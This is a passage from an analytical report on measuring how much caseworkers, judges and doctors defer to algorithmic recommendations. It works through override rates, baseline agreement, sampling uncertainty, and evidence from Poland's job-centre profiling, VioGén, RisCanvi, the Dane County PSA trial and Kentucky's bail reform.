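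Changing the assumed cut-off has the largest effect in the table, even though the caseworkers' decisions stay the same. Suppose 60 applicants scored between 40 and 44, and caseworkers granted 55 of them the payment. If the system recommended refusal below 40 points, those 55 grants are matches and the 5 refusals are overrides. If the auditor assumes a cut-off of 45, the 5 refusals become matches and the 55 grants become overrides, which raises the total number of overrides from 40 to 90. The right cut-off is the one the caseworker saw when she made the decision. Organisations do change their cut-offs. Euronews (2024) reports a claim by the psychologist Andrés Pueyo that those in charge of RisCanvi can change its points so that more or fewer people leave prison. A rate that covers periods before and after such a change mixes two sets of recommendations. If the decision-maker saw only a score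 and no cut-off applied, there is no override rate to calculate, and the analyst has to examine how decisions varied with the score.

Only final decisions count as overrides, so the office's override rate is 4% even if caseworkers first departed from 65 recommendations and supervisors restored 25 of them. The final decision determines what happened to the applicant, which is what a court needs to know if it is asking whether the output was decisive. The first decision is also worth recording because it is better evidence of what the caseworker did with the file. The 25 reversals are evidence about the supervisors, particularly if they check departures but approve decisions that match the recommendation without reading them. If a tribunal overturns a refusal a year later, that belongs in a separate column because it was not part of the office's own procedure.

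An auditor should set all these rules before looking at the results and publish the underlying counts, so that the organisation can't simply choose the 9% figure or its opponent the 3.3% figure.

### Adverse and favourable recommendations

The overall rate also doesn't show whom the overrides helped. Suppose that the software recommended refusal in 100 of the month's 1,000 cases and a grant in the other 900, and that every case now has a decision. The overall override rate is still 4%. If all 40 overrides were of adverse recommendations, caseworkers rejected 40% of the proposed refusals and none of the proposed grants. If all 40 were of favourable recommendations, caseworkers carried out every proposed refusal and also refused 40 people for whom the software had recommended a grant. The adverse override rate is then 0% and the favourable one 4.4%.

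The overall rate is a weighted average, here 0.1 times the adverse rate plus 0.9 times the favourable rate. When adverse recommendations are rare, they barely affect the overall rate, so it is not a substitute for the adverse rate, which is the one that matters under SCHUFA.

The overall override rate can be used to set an upper limit on the override rate for adverse recommendations. The limit is the overall rate divided by the share of recommendations that were adverse, since at most every override fell in that group. In this month it is 4% divided by 10%, or 40%, which is too high to be of much use. The limit is more informative when overrides are very rare. In Poland, clerks changed 0.6% of profiles in the tool's first half-year. The third profile gave access to the least help, and according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues it held between 29% and 35% of unemployed people at the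 end of each year from 2015 to 2019. If its share was also about 30% in 2014, clerks moved at most 2% of the people assigned to it (0.6% divided by 30%), so adherence to the least favourable result was at least 98%.

### Differences between decision-makers

If ten caseworkers each handle 100 cases in a month and make 40 overrides between them, the office's override rate is 4%. The rate is the same whether each caseworker makes four overrides or one makes all 40. But if one makes them all, the other 900 applicants had a caseworker who followed every recommendation that month. A report on the office should therefore give the number of caseworkers who made no overrides, along with the spread among the rest.

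Some of that spread is chance. If every caseworker overrides 4% of recommendations on average, one who handles 100 cases has a 1.7% chance of making no overrides, and the chance that at least one of the ten makes none is about 16%. A single caseworker with no overrides is therefore only weak evidence that she works differently from her colleagues. Nine with no overrides would be overwhelming evidence of a difference, but it could still have an innocent explanation, such as the office sending all its disputed applications to one experienced person. Comparisons are fairest when the office allocates cases at random. Otherwise, the analyst should compare caseworkers on similar files with the same recommendation.

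The Polish ministry's figures for the first half-year allow a rough check of this kind. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues report that 51.7% of the staff who did the profiling made no corrections, and that in 32% of offices nobody did. The staff figure could be due to chance, since if every clerk had corrected 0.6% of profiles, about half would have made no corrections after 110 cases each. The office figure is much harder to explain that way. At the same 0.6% rate, an office that profiled 1,000 people would have had about a 1 in 400 chance of recording no corrections. Unless a great many offices profiled only a couple of hundred people, practice must have differed between them, which fits the reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

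### Sampling uncertainty and the rule of three

An auditor who finds no overrides in a sample of cases cannot conclude that the true rate is zero. Suppose she draws 300 cases and finds no overrides. If the true override rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% at a true rate of 1% and about 0.2% at 2%. By the usual 95% standard, she can rule out rates above about 1%, but not rates of 0.5% or 0.9%.

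Under the general version, the *rule of three*, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n* after *n* independent cases with no overrides. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. A sample of 30 cases with no overrides is therefore consistent with a true rate of nearly 10%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an auditor needs about 3,000 cases with no overrides.

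The *n* has to count only the cases the question is about. If caseworkers in the benefits office overrode none of the 100 adverse recommendations, the upper limit on the override rate for adverse recommendations is 3%, regardless of how many favourable ones they handled. If they overrode 40 of the 100, a standard 95% interval runs from about 31% to 50%. The interval for the overall override rate of 4%, based on all 1,000 cases, runs from about 3% to 5.4%.

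If a month's log is complete and the dispute concerns only that month, the office knows its override rate exactly. The rate is uncertain evidence of the office's general practice, or of how it treated an applicant in a month for which no log survives.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Decisions by one person resemble each other, so 300 cases from ten caseworkers contain less information than 300 cases from 300 caseworkers. If all 300 come from a single caseworker, they reveal almost nothing about her colleagues, even though they reveal a lot about her. Statisticians adjust for this resemblance with the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases per person and ρ measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical decisions. With 30 cases per caseworker and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.9. The 300 cases then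 contain about as much information as 77 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 3.9%. An auditor can't estimate ρ from a sample with no overrides, and so has to take a value from other data or show how the limit changes under several values.

Samples can also over-represent some prescribers by design. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined responses to warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys. It sampled 200 overrides from frequent overriders and 100 from other prescribers, excluding anyone with 20 alerts or fewer. That is a sensible way to learn about frequent overriders, but a simple average of the 300 would give them too much weight. If they were responsible for 20% of all overrides, and reviewers judged 60% of theirs justified against 90% for everyone else, the simple average would be 70%, while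 weighting each group by its true share would give 84%.

### Published rates and what they count

Arguments about whether a person or an algorithm decides repeatedly cite the same four sets of figures. These figures differ in age and reliability, and they do not all use the same kind of denominator.

The Polish figure has the clearest origin. A 2014 labour ministry report found that clerks accepted 99.4% of the profiles the tool generated in its first half-year. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues thought corrections had probably become more common in later years, and two of them have since put the correction rate at below 4%. Clerks still rarely overrode the tool, but the rate could be several times the 0.6% implied by the figure people usually quote. The government withdrew the tool in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it.

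The same researchers surveyed one randomly chosen member of staff in each of 190 job centres in 2019, and asked what they did when a profile seemed wrong. Of those who answered, 18% said they always corrected it, 40% usually did, 9% did so about half the time, 24% usually left it alone, and 9% never corrected it. These figures are shares of staff, and the question covered only cases in which staff disagreed with the tool, so the figures cannot be compared with the 0.6%. If the responses are accurate, most staff usually corrected profiles they thought were wrong. Corrections could still have been rare overall if staff seldom disagreed with the tool, or if they changed the answers used to produce the profile instead of the profile itself.

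The override rate for Spain's VioGén is much less well documented. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, police ask her a series of questions and the software scores the risk that he will attack her again. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), written without access to the system's code or data, says that the score "remains unaltered 95% of the time" and cites a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also cites a 2014 study, but gives neither the number of assessments nor the period. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that officials were still saying police accepted the scores about 95% of the time. That could be a new measurement or the old one repeated. Anyone who wants to rely on the figure in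 court should start with Zurita Bayona's data.

The audit also shows how easily a share of scores can be confused with a share of officers. In another passage, Eticas writes that 95% of police officers chose not to alter the score. If every officer altered one score in 20, 95% of the scores would stand, but no officer would have accepted them all.

For the woman, a low score is the adverse recommendation, because it brings less protection. AlgorithmWatch says officers could raise the score by hand. If they could only raise it, they could not override a score already at the highest level, and those cases should not count towards the rate. The overall 95% does not show whether officers questioned low scores more often than high ones, so a more useful figure would be how often they raised a low score. The New York Times found that in a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the system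 had assessed, 55 of the victims had been scored as at negligible or low risk.

Spain has also changed the tool at least twice since 2014. A new protocol in March 2019 added a separate calculation for the risk of a lethal attack, and AlgorithmWatch reports that the number of cases rated high risk almost doubled. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, and the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción nº 1/2025* (2025) set out a new police protocol for the successor, VioGén-2. The 2014 rate reflects an earlier set of questions and scores, so it should not be used as a measurement of VioGén-2.

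The claim that professionals change about 3% of RisCanvi's results is unconfirmed. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* supports the general picture. It reports that the professionals who make the final decision seem to agree with the algorithm in the great majority of cases, but that could mean 97% or 85%. Without a period and a denominator, the 3% also cannot be tied to a version of the tool. RisCanvi has distinguished between several kinds of reoffending since 2016, according to Euronews, and Ara reported in February 2025 that the Catalan government would update the algorithm that year.

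Hospital drug alerts seem to show the opposite, with people rejecting most of what the software proposes. In their systematic review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) note that numerous studies have found frequent overrides. In the two Saudi hospitals, prescribers overrode 95% of 4,446,730 alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found a lower rate in American primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where prescribers overrode 60% of 24,849 drug interaction warnings from 2009 to 2011. Those practices had screened out clinically unimportant alerts, which may explain part of the gap, although the Saudi figure also covers other kinds of alert. Changing which warnings appear changes the denominator, so neither rate should be applied to a present-day system without a new count.

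Most of the contrast with Poland comes from what the denominator includes. The Polish tool produced a profile for everyone, including the people a clerk would have classified the same way. A drug alert appears only when the software flags an order the doctor has already entered, so every alert begins with a disagreement. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports 38 alerts per 100 medications ordered for outpatients. If doctors overrode 95% of those as well, they overrode about 36 alerts per 100 orders. If the absence of an alert counts as a recommendation to go ahead, at least 64% of orders ended as the software proposed, compared with 5% when only alerts are counted.

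The same hospitals generated 323 alerts per 100 inpatient medications, so a doctor confirming one order could add three or more overrides to the total. The 4.4 million alerts therefore represent far fewer separate decisions.

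## Separating the algorithm's influence from ordinary agreement

Even a complete log usually yields only the adherence rate. Measuring influence also takes the baseline agreement, which someone has to estimate.

### The share of would-be disagreements that change

Write *A* for the adherence rate and *a* for baseline agreement. Without the recommendation, a share 1 − *a* of decisions would have differed from it. Call these the would-be disagreements. If the recommendation turned some of them into matches and had no other effect, it changed *A* − *a* of all decisions. The share of would-be disagreements that it changed is therefore

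(*A* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

The result is 0 if the recommendation changed nothing and 1 if no disagreement remained. A result close to 1 means the recommendation is practically binding. The table applies the formula to 1,000 cases with an adherence rate of 95%.

| Baseline agreement | Would-be disagreements | Decisions changed | Share of would-be disagreements changed | Share of the 950 matches caused by the recommendation |
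|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 60 | 10 | 17% | 1% |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 5% |
| 80% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 16% |
| 60% | 400 | 350 | 88% | 37% |

When people would mostly have agreed with the algorithm anyway, a small error in the baseline agreement rate has a large effect on the estimate of its influence. If adherence is 95% and a study puts the baseline at 94% when the true figure is 93%, the algorithm changed 29% of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against it, not 17%. With the same adherence and a baseline of 60%, a one-point error moves the result by about a third of a point.

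An investigator who has no baseline can still use the formula to work out how high the baseline would have to be for the software to have had little influence. At the 99.4% acceptance rate first reported for Poland's job centres, the tool turned at least 90% of would-be disagreements into agreement, unless the clerks, working alone, would have chosen the same profile for more than 94% of people. So much agreement seems unlikely with three profiles to choose from. But if clerks corrected 4% of profiles, the upper limit in the later estimate, the same conclusion holds only if the baseline was 60% or less, and it is far from obvious that it was that low. The calculation also assumes that the tool determined every profile, although some clerks chose answers that would produce the profile they wanted.

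The formula should be applied separately to adverse and favourable recommendations. In the benefits office that recommended 300 refusals and 700 grants, the software changed the decision in 70 of the 120 cases where officials would otherwise have disagreed with it, or 58%. For refusals it changed 54 of 60, or 90%, and for grants only 16 of 60, or 27%. A court relying on the overall figure would underestimate the software's influence on the decisions that harmed people.

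A refused applicant may want to know how likely it is that the recommendation caused her own refusal. This requires a different fraction, (*A* − *a*) / *A*, with both rates taken from adverse recommendations. In the same office it is 54 out of 294, or 18%. The software overcame nine in ten of the caseworkers' would-be objections to a refusal, but it caused fewer than one in five of the refusals it recommended, because most of those applicants would have been refused anyway. Statistics alone can show that a recommendation more likely than not caused a particular refusal only if adherence is more than twice the baseline. Evidence from her own file, such as proof that her income was under the limit, could change that probability considerably.

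### When a recommendation pushes people away

All these calculations assume that *A* and *a* describe the same kinds of cases and the same people, and that the software would have recommended the same thing whether or not anyone saw it. They also assume that seeing a recommendation never leads someone to decide against it when she would have made the recommended decision without seeing it.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, set out what this last assumption excludes. In their running example, a manager decides whether to hire an applicant, and the software recommends hiring, recommends rejection or sends no recommendation. For any applicant, the manager has a decision she would make in each of these three situations. That gives eight possible patterns, which they sort into four types of response:

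- *Ignore*: she makes the same decision in all three situations.
- *Comply*: she does whatever the software recommends.
- *Defy*: she does the opposite of whatever it recommends.
- *Change*: she decides one way if she gets no recommendation and the other way if she gets either one.

The type describes a manager's response to one applicant, so the same manager can comply with the software on one application and ignore it on the next.

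McLaughlin and Spiess then rule out defying and changing, and call this assumption monotonicity. Under it, a recommendation to hire can turn a rejection into a hire but never the reverse. They argue that the excluded responses are hard to justify unless the algorithm is badly designed, the manager has perverse incentives, or her own information is oddly related to the algorithm's.

A caseworker whose manager wants to see some overrides, for example, may reject recommendations she agrees with. Another caseworker, who has learned that the software misses undeclared income, may treat its recommendation to grant a payment as a reason to look for such income.

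If this happens, *A* − *a* is only the net effect, which is the share of decisions pulled towards the recommendation minus the share pushed away from it. In the top row of the table, 940 of 1,000 decisions would have matched anyway and 950 did. The simplest explanation is that the software changed 10 decisions. But it could have changed 110, by turning all 60 would-be disagreements into matches and leading caseworkers to override 50 recommendations they would otherwise have agreed with. The share of would-be disagreements that became matches could therefore be anything from 17% to 100%.

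At a baseline of 60%, the same reasoning gives a narrower range, from 88% to 100%. The formula always gives the minimum, so a high result still holds if the assumption fails, but a low result may be too low. If the baseline is higher than the adherence rate, the formula gives a negative number, which means the recommendation pushed some people away from the option it favored, unless the difference is due to chance.

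Even under monotonicity, recommendations can change decisions in both directions, turning some grants into refusals and some refusals into grants. In the benefits office, the software created 54 refusals and prevented 16, so refusals rose by 38, from 300 to 338. An economist who compared only the refusal rates with and without the software would find 38 changed decisions instead of 70, and would have found none if the software had created and prevented the same number of refusals.

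### Showing the recommendation at random

The most reliable way to estimate the baseline is to randomize whether the recommendation is shown. The software calculates one for every case, displays it in a random half and stores it unseen in the rest. Because the split is random, the two halves contain similar cases. People make the final decision in every case, and the match rate estimates *a* in the hidden half and *A* in the displayed half.

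The number of cases required depends heavily on how often people would agree with the software anyway. An office needs about 8,000 cases in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a baseline of 94% and adherence of 95%, but only about 20 in each to detect a difference between 60% and 95%. An inconclusive trial of a few hundred cases is therefore decent evidence that the software isn't practically binding on people who would often have disagreed with it, but it provides little evidence about people who would nearly always have agreed.

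The main weakness of hiding the software's recommendations in half of the cases is that the software may still influence those decisions. A caseworker who sees the other recommendations may learn that the software refuses people with two recent addresses, and start refusing them herself when no recommendation is shown. The trial then overestimates how often caseworkers would agree with the software on their own, and so underestimates its influence. Assigning each caseworker or office to a single condition reduces this problem, but the trial then needs many more cases because decisions by the same person resemble each other.

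McLaughlin and Spiess also point out that once a system is in use, people may decide differently even when they see no recommendation, for instance because they have more time for the cases the system leaves to them. A trial run inside a working system therefore measures the effect of showing a recommendation, but not the overall effect of adopting the system, which could be larger or smaller.

### The Dane County trial

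Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe was the first randomised trial of an algorithmic risk score in real court decisions. It took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, at the hearing where a commissioner, a court official, decides how to release someone after an arrest. The commissioner can allow a signature bond, where the person promises to return to court and pays nothing, or require cash bail, where the person must deposit money to get out.

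The tool under test was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A second set of rules combined the scores with local considerations and recommended a type of release. Commissioners could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

Court staff calculated the PSA for every case, but gave the commissioner a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the history behind them only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk issued the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew which were coming, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. In every case, commissioners also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and they sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job and family, so they had information that the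 tool did not use.

The trial assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The first analysis used 1,891 cases from the first 12 months, one for each person arrested. Imai and colleagues found that the printout had little overall effect on decisions. Commissioners gave signature bonds in 705 of 943 cases without the printout and 705 of 948 with it. The difference is less than half a percentage point, with a 95% interval of roughly four points either way.

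A reader could take this to mean that commissioners ignored the tool. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reanalysed a slightly updated version of the data. They compared each decision with the recommendation for that case, including the recommendations that commissioners never saw. They grouped the recommendations into two kinds, signature bond and cash bail.

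| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail set, where recommended | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Signature bond given, where recommended | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| All decisions matching the recommendation | 659 of 943 (70%) | 716 of 948 (76%) |
| All signature bonds | 705 of 943 (75%) | 705 of 948 (74%) |

Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0, 95% interval about 1.7 to 9.5). Cash bail and signature bonds each became more common in cases where the tool recommended them. These changes cancelled out almost exactly in the total, which is why the first analysis found so little effect.

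By the formula, the recommendation changed about 19% of the decisions that would otherwise have disagreed with it, with a rough 95% interval of 6% to 30%. It had some influence but was far from practically binding. An auditor with only the right-hand column would see commissioners following the tool in three out of four cases, but could not tell that they would have done much the same without it. The split by type of recommendation is less certain. The rise for cash bail has an interval of about 1 to 16 points, and the smaller rise for signature bonds could be chance.

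Imai and colleagues also found hints that the printout led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom the tool scored as risky. Signature bonds rose from 79% to 84% among women and fell from 74% to 72% among men. With only 400 women in the data, the difference among women could easily be chance too.

Both analyses rest on interim data covering about 40% of the cases in the trial. The final results are consistent with them. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, commissioners gave signature bonds in 45% of cases with the printout and 58% without it. Most of the drop in signature bonds was offset by more cash bail of $500 or less.

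The trial measured the effect of the printout as a whole and cannot separate the recommendation from the scores printed beside it. When the commissioner received the printout, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer did too, and either could use it in argument. A commissioner who never looked at it might still have been swayed by a lawyer who had. This wider effect is the relevant one for a court asking how far the tool affected people's treatment, but it combines commissioners' own deference to the tool with the influence of the lawyers' arguments.

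Both analyses also assume no spillover, meaning that a printout in one case did not affect decisions in another. Both used only first arrests to make this more plausible, and Imai and colleagues checked the data for such effects and report evidence supporting the assumption. Using only first arrests rules out influence from a printout at the same person's earlier hearing, but it does less to rule out a commissioner gradually learning how the tool scores people.

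This comparison will not be possible for the county's later adherence rates. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from January 2020 the county would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody, leaving no group whose assessments were hidden.

### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

Many organisations will never agree to hide recommendations, but researchers can still estimate the recommendations' influence on cases near a cut-off score. If the benefits office's software recommends refusal below 40 points, applicants with 39 and 40 points are nearly identical but receive opposite recommendations. Suppose caseworkers refuse 80% of applicants just below the cut-off and 30% of those just above it. If nothing else changes at the cut-off, the recommendation explains the difference of 50 percentage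 points.

This jump compares one recommendation with its opposite, while the formula compares a recommendation with none, so the jump and the formula's share are different quantities. In McLaughlin and Spiess's terms, the jump estimates how often people comply. That includes cases in which the caseworker would have reached the recommended decision anyway but would have switched if the software had recommended the reverse. Half of all borderline decisions depended on which recommendation appeared, but the jump does not show how many of them would have been different with no recommendation.

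The comparison also covers only borderline cases. Caseworkers are likely to have their weakest opinions about these, so the software may influence those decisions more than decisions about applicants who score 5 or 95. Staff who enter the data can push an applicant's score over the cutoff, so an analyst should check whether unusually many applicants score just on the favourable side.

The comparison fails if something else changes at the same score, as happened in Kentucky. From June 2011, judges there received a recommendation not to set money bail for defendants whose risk score fell below the line between moderate and high. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that other relevant factors also changed at that line. A simple comparison of the two sides would have attributed those factors' effects to the recommendation.

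Before June 2011, judges already received each defendant's predicted risk, but no recommendation. The other factors were also present then. Albright therefore measured the jump in lenient decisions at the line before and after the reform, and subtracted the first from the second. For example, if lenient decisions were 5 percentage points more common just below the line before the reform and 17 points more common after it, the recommendation would account for 12 points. In the actual data, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 50% for cases near the line.

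This result also separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the score, which the Dane County trial could not do. Judges already had the risk information, so the new recommendations should have changed nothing if they worked only by informing judges about risk. The result is evidence against a vendor's argument that its product merely supplies a score and that the cut-off printed beside it is a detail. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a lenient decision goes wrong.

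### Recording the person's view first

An office can also ask each caseworker to enter a provisional decision before the software displays its own. This measures the baseline directly, and it is the only one of these designs that identifies the cases in which someone switched, including switches away from the recommendation. Suppose 880 of 1,000 provisional decisions match the software and 950 final ones do. The formula gives 58%. If 75 decisions moved towards the recommendation and 5 moved away, the true share of disagreements that became matches is 75 out of 120, or 63%.

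With hospital drug alerts, the doctor's order records what the doctor had decided before seeing the alert. An alert appears only when the system disagrees with the order, so the baseline agreement is zero and the formula reduces to the adherence rate. The 95% override rate in the two Saudi hospitals therefore means that the alerts led doctors to change at most 5% of the flagged orders. The true figure may be lower, since some doctors would have corrected the order anyway.

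Writing down an opinion before seeing the software's answer changes how people decide, and this weakens the method. A caseworker who has committed herself may defend her first answer, so the software appears less influential than it would be in normal work. Another may enter a guess instead of a considered judgement because she knows the software's answer is coming, and then switch to that answer, which makes the software appear more influential.

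An office can test whether recording a view first changes caseworkers' final decisions by asking only a random half of them to do it. If that half matches the software as often as everyone else does, the extra step probably had little effect. If it matches much less often, the recorded views are a poor guide to normal practice, although recording them may be an easy way to get staff to think for themselves.

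### Comparing decisions before and after adoption

The weakest of the four designs is often the only one available. The analyst runs the software on files that people decided before it arrived and counts how often its recommendations match their decisions. This match rate is the baseline for the period after adoption. It will be too high if the developers trained the software on those same decisions, because a model generally fits the cases it learned from better than new ones. The analyst should therefore use old files that the developers left out of training.

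The greater problem is that a new law, a recession or a new manager can alter decisions in the same month as the software. Organisations also tend to adopt a tool as part of a wider reform. Dane County changed the timing of first hearings early in its own project so that defendants would see a court official sooner, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*. A before-and-after comparison would have mixed the effects of the PSA with those of the new timetable. The randomised trial avoided this because any such change applied equally to odd and even case numbers.

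Kentucky's reform is the best-known example of the before-and-after approach. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, the law professor Megan Stevenson tracked decisions over time and looked for an abrupt shift when the rules changed. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the state made risk assessments mandatory. The rise was larger for people the tool rated as low or moderate risk.

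That pattern suggests that the tool had an effect, since the reform favoured the same groups. But a simple comparison over time cannot rule out a general shift towards leniency or show which part of the reform mattered. Albright addressed the first problem by using high-risk defendants as a comparison group. They got no new recommendation in June 2011, so the change in their treatment shows the general trend in bail decisions. After subtracting that change, Albright found a rise in lenient decisions of 10 to 15 points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and no sign that trends for the two groups had been diverging before the reform.

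The subtraction assumes that the reform did not affect decisions in high-risk cases, which is open to doubt. McLaughlin and Spiess note that the meaning of a recommendation depends on how the system gives recommendations overall. A judge who knew that the state recommended leniency for everyone below the risk cutoff might have taken the lack of a recommendation for a high-risk defendant as a warning. If this made judges stricter with high-risk defendants, the comparison overstates the effect on those below the cutoff. Albright tested how much problems of this general kind could change the results, and the effect remained significant under conservative adjustments.

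Most would-be disagreements remained after the rise, although Albright describes it as an increase of about 50%. If 10 to 15 points amounted to a 50% increase, judges had been making lenient decisions in only about 20% to 30% of these cases, and afterwards made them in about 30% to 45%. By the formula, the recommendation changed between 13% and 21% of would-be disagreements. The estimate for Dane County is similar, and most disagreements remained there too, but the two estimates measure different things because Kentucky's judges already had the scores, while Dane County's commissioners received scores and recommendation together.

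The average also hides differences between judges. Albright found that Black defendants gained less from a lenient recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants responded less to lenient recommendations. An average for Kentucky would therefore be poor evidence of the recommendation's influence in any one courtroom.

The conclusion also depends on whether the outcome measured is bail decisions or incarceration. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia found that the tools had little to no impact on incarceration rates, even though they recommended less incarceration for many defendants. Release without bail could still have risen, because some of the people released would otherwise have paid bail and gone home.

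The effect in Kentucky also faded. The Intercept reports that more than half of the initial rise had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, and Stevenson said that judges were returning to their earlier habits. The decline was measured by comparing different periods, so changes in the cases or in other rules may have contributed to it. Even so, an estimate of the algorithm's influence from 2011 would not have been a reliable guide to a bail hearing in 2016. Such estimates therefore need a date, and there is more reason to repeat them as they age.

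## Finding what makes people follow a recommendation

An estimate of influence shows how many decisions a recommendation changed, but not why people changed them. Suppose two benefits offices each follow 85 of 100 recommended refusals, and caseworkers in both would have refused 45 of the same 100 applicants without the software. In one office, caseworkers have compared the software's past recommendations with the results of appeals and learned that it detects income they miss. In the other, anyone who rejects a recommendation must fill in a form and defend the decision to a manager. Adherence and influence are the same in both offices, but the second has a much weaker claim that its staff use their own judgement.

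People who follow software because they trust it respond to its accuracy, while people who follow it under pressure respond to the consequences of rejecting its advice. An auditor can therefore look for a date when one of these changed and the other didn't. If an office stopped requiring a form for overrides in March, left the software alone and saw overrides triple, the form had probably been discouraging them. If overrides rose after a circular warned that the software misread pension records, and rose only in pension cases, staff were paying attention to accuracy. A caseworker with good reason to trust the software should also be able to name the kinds of case it gets wrong.

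### Pressures to comply and how to find them

Lack of time is the simplest pressure to follow a recommendation. Staffing plans and caseload figures show how much time staff have for each case. If four caseworkers each work 125 hours a month and share 1,000 applications, they have 30 minutes per application. If a proper reading takes 40 minutes, they can't read every file properly. The log can then show whether adherence rises on the busiest days when the applications are no different.

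Some systems ask for a reason only when someone rejects the recommendation, as Poland's profiling tool did. The user manual or a screen recording will show how many fields and clicks it takes to accept or reject a recommendation. Paperwork can change what officials do even when they have wide discretion. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025) cites Mummolo's research on New York police, who made fewer street stops once they had to document them more fully. Their searches also found contraband more often, so the paperwork seems to have discouraged weaker stops in particular.

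The written procedure should show whether a supervisor has to approve departures from the recommendation. A log that keeps both the first and the final decision will show how often supervisors reverse departures compared with decisions that match the recommendation. If reversals are rare, caseworkers may have stopped proposing departures they expect a supervisor to reject, so an interviewer should ask them about the last departure they considered and dropped.

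Employers can set performance targets for adherence itself, as alleged in a US health insurance case covered later, or for output. Performance plans, team dashboards and managers' emails should show both kinds. A cap on overrides also affects the log: if the cap is 3%, individual rates cluster just below 3% and overrides become rare towards the end of the month. A target for cases closed per day is easier to overlook because it doesn't refer to the software, but it penalises anyone who takes time to question a recommendation.

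Fear of blame rarely appears in an organisation's written policies, so an auditor can use personnel files to compare what happened to caseworkers whose overrides turned out badly with what happened to those who followed equally bad advice. Interviews help too, but only if someone outside the management chain conducts them in confidence.

When a form is pre-filled with the recommendation, a caseworker accepts it by doing nothing. Screenshots and the software's settings show whether the decision field is already complete when she opens the case. The office can measure the effect of pre-filling by leaving the field blank in a random half of cases while still showing the recommendation.

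A caseworker may also follow the recommendation because she lacks the information to question it. Access permissions show which of the applicant's records she can open, and the log shows which ones she did open. An interviewer can show her a past case and ask why the software recommended refusal. If she has no way of knowing, she is like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior, for whom approval is the sensible choice. In that case, giving her the file might change her decisions, but removing the fear of blame would not.

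### When a mistake costs more if it goes against advice

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model how fear of blame affects a decision. A person chooses between a safe action, such as jailing a defendant, and a risky one, such as releasing him. In the benefits office, refusal is the safe action for the caseworker if her managers mainly notice payments to people who turn out to be ineligible.

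In the model, a recommendation gives her information, which changes how likely she thinks it is that the applicant is ineligible. It also makes one kind of mistake worse for her, because she expects more blame for a wrongful payment if the software recommended refusal. McLaughlin and Spiess call such preferences *recommendation-dependent*. A recommendation can have this second effect even without blame from an employer, because people tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and a recommendation can set the point from which they measure a loss.

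Let *c*₁ be the cost to her of refusing an eligible applicant, *c*₂ the cost of paying an ineligible one, and Δ the extra cost if she made that payment against advice. When the software recommends refusal, she grants the payment only if the probability that the applicant is ineligible, given the file and the recommendation, is no higher than

*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ)

Suppose each mistake carries a loss of 1. Without extra blame, the threshold is 1/2, so she pays anyone she thinks is more likely eligible than not. If Δ is 3, the threshold falls to 1/5. Suppose an applicant's file contains a convincing letter from a former employer, which the software can't read. Even allowing for the recommendation, the caseworker puts the chance that he is ineligible at 30%. Refusing him has an expected loss of 0.7. Paying him would have an expected loss of 0.3 without the extra blame, but with it the loss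 is 0.3 × 4, or 1.2, so she refuses him even though she believes he probably qualifies.

The same calculation can explain the 85 refusals in the office with the form. Without a recommendation, caseworkers would have refused 45 of the 100 applicants. After seeing it, they think 60 are more likely than not to be ineligible. They give another 25 a 20% to 50% chance of being ineligible, and the last 15 a chance below 20%. If they expected no extra blame, they would refuse only the 60. Because they do expect it, they refuse the 25 as well. The recommendation therefore changed 40 decisions, 15 because of the information it gave and 25 because caseworkers expected blame. If those 25 applicants have an average 30% chance of being ineligible, the office turns away about 17 eligible people to avoid paying about 8 ineligible ones.

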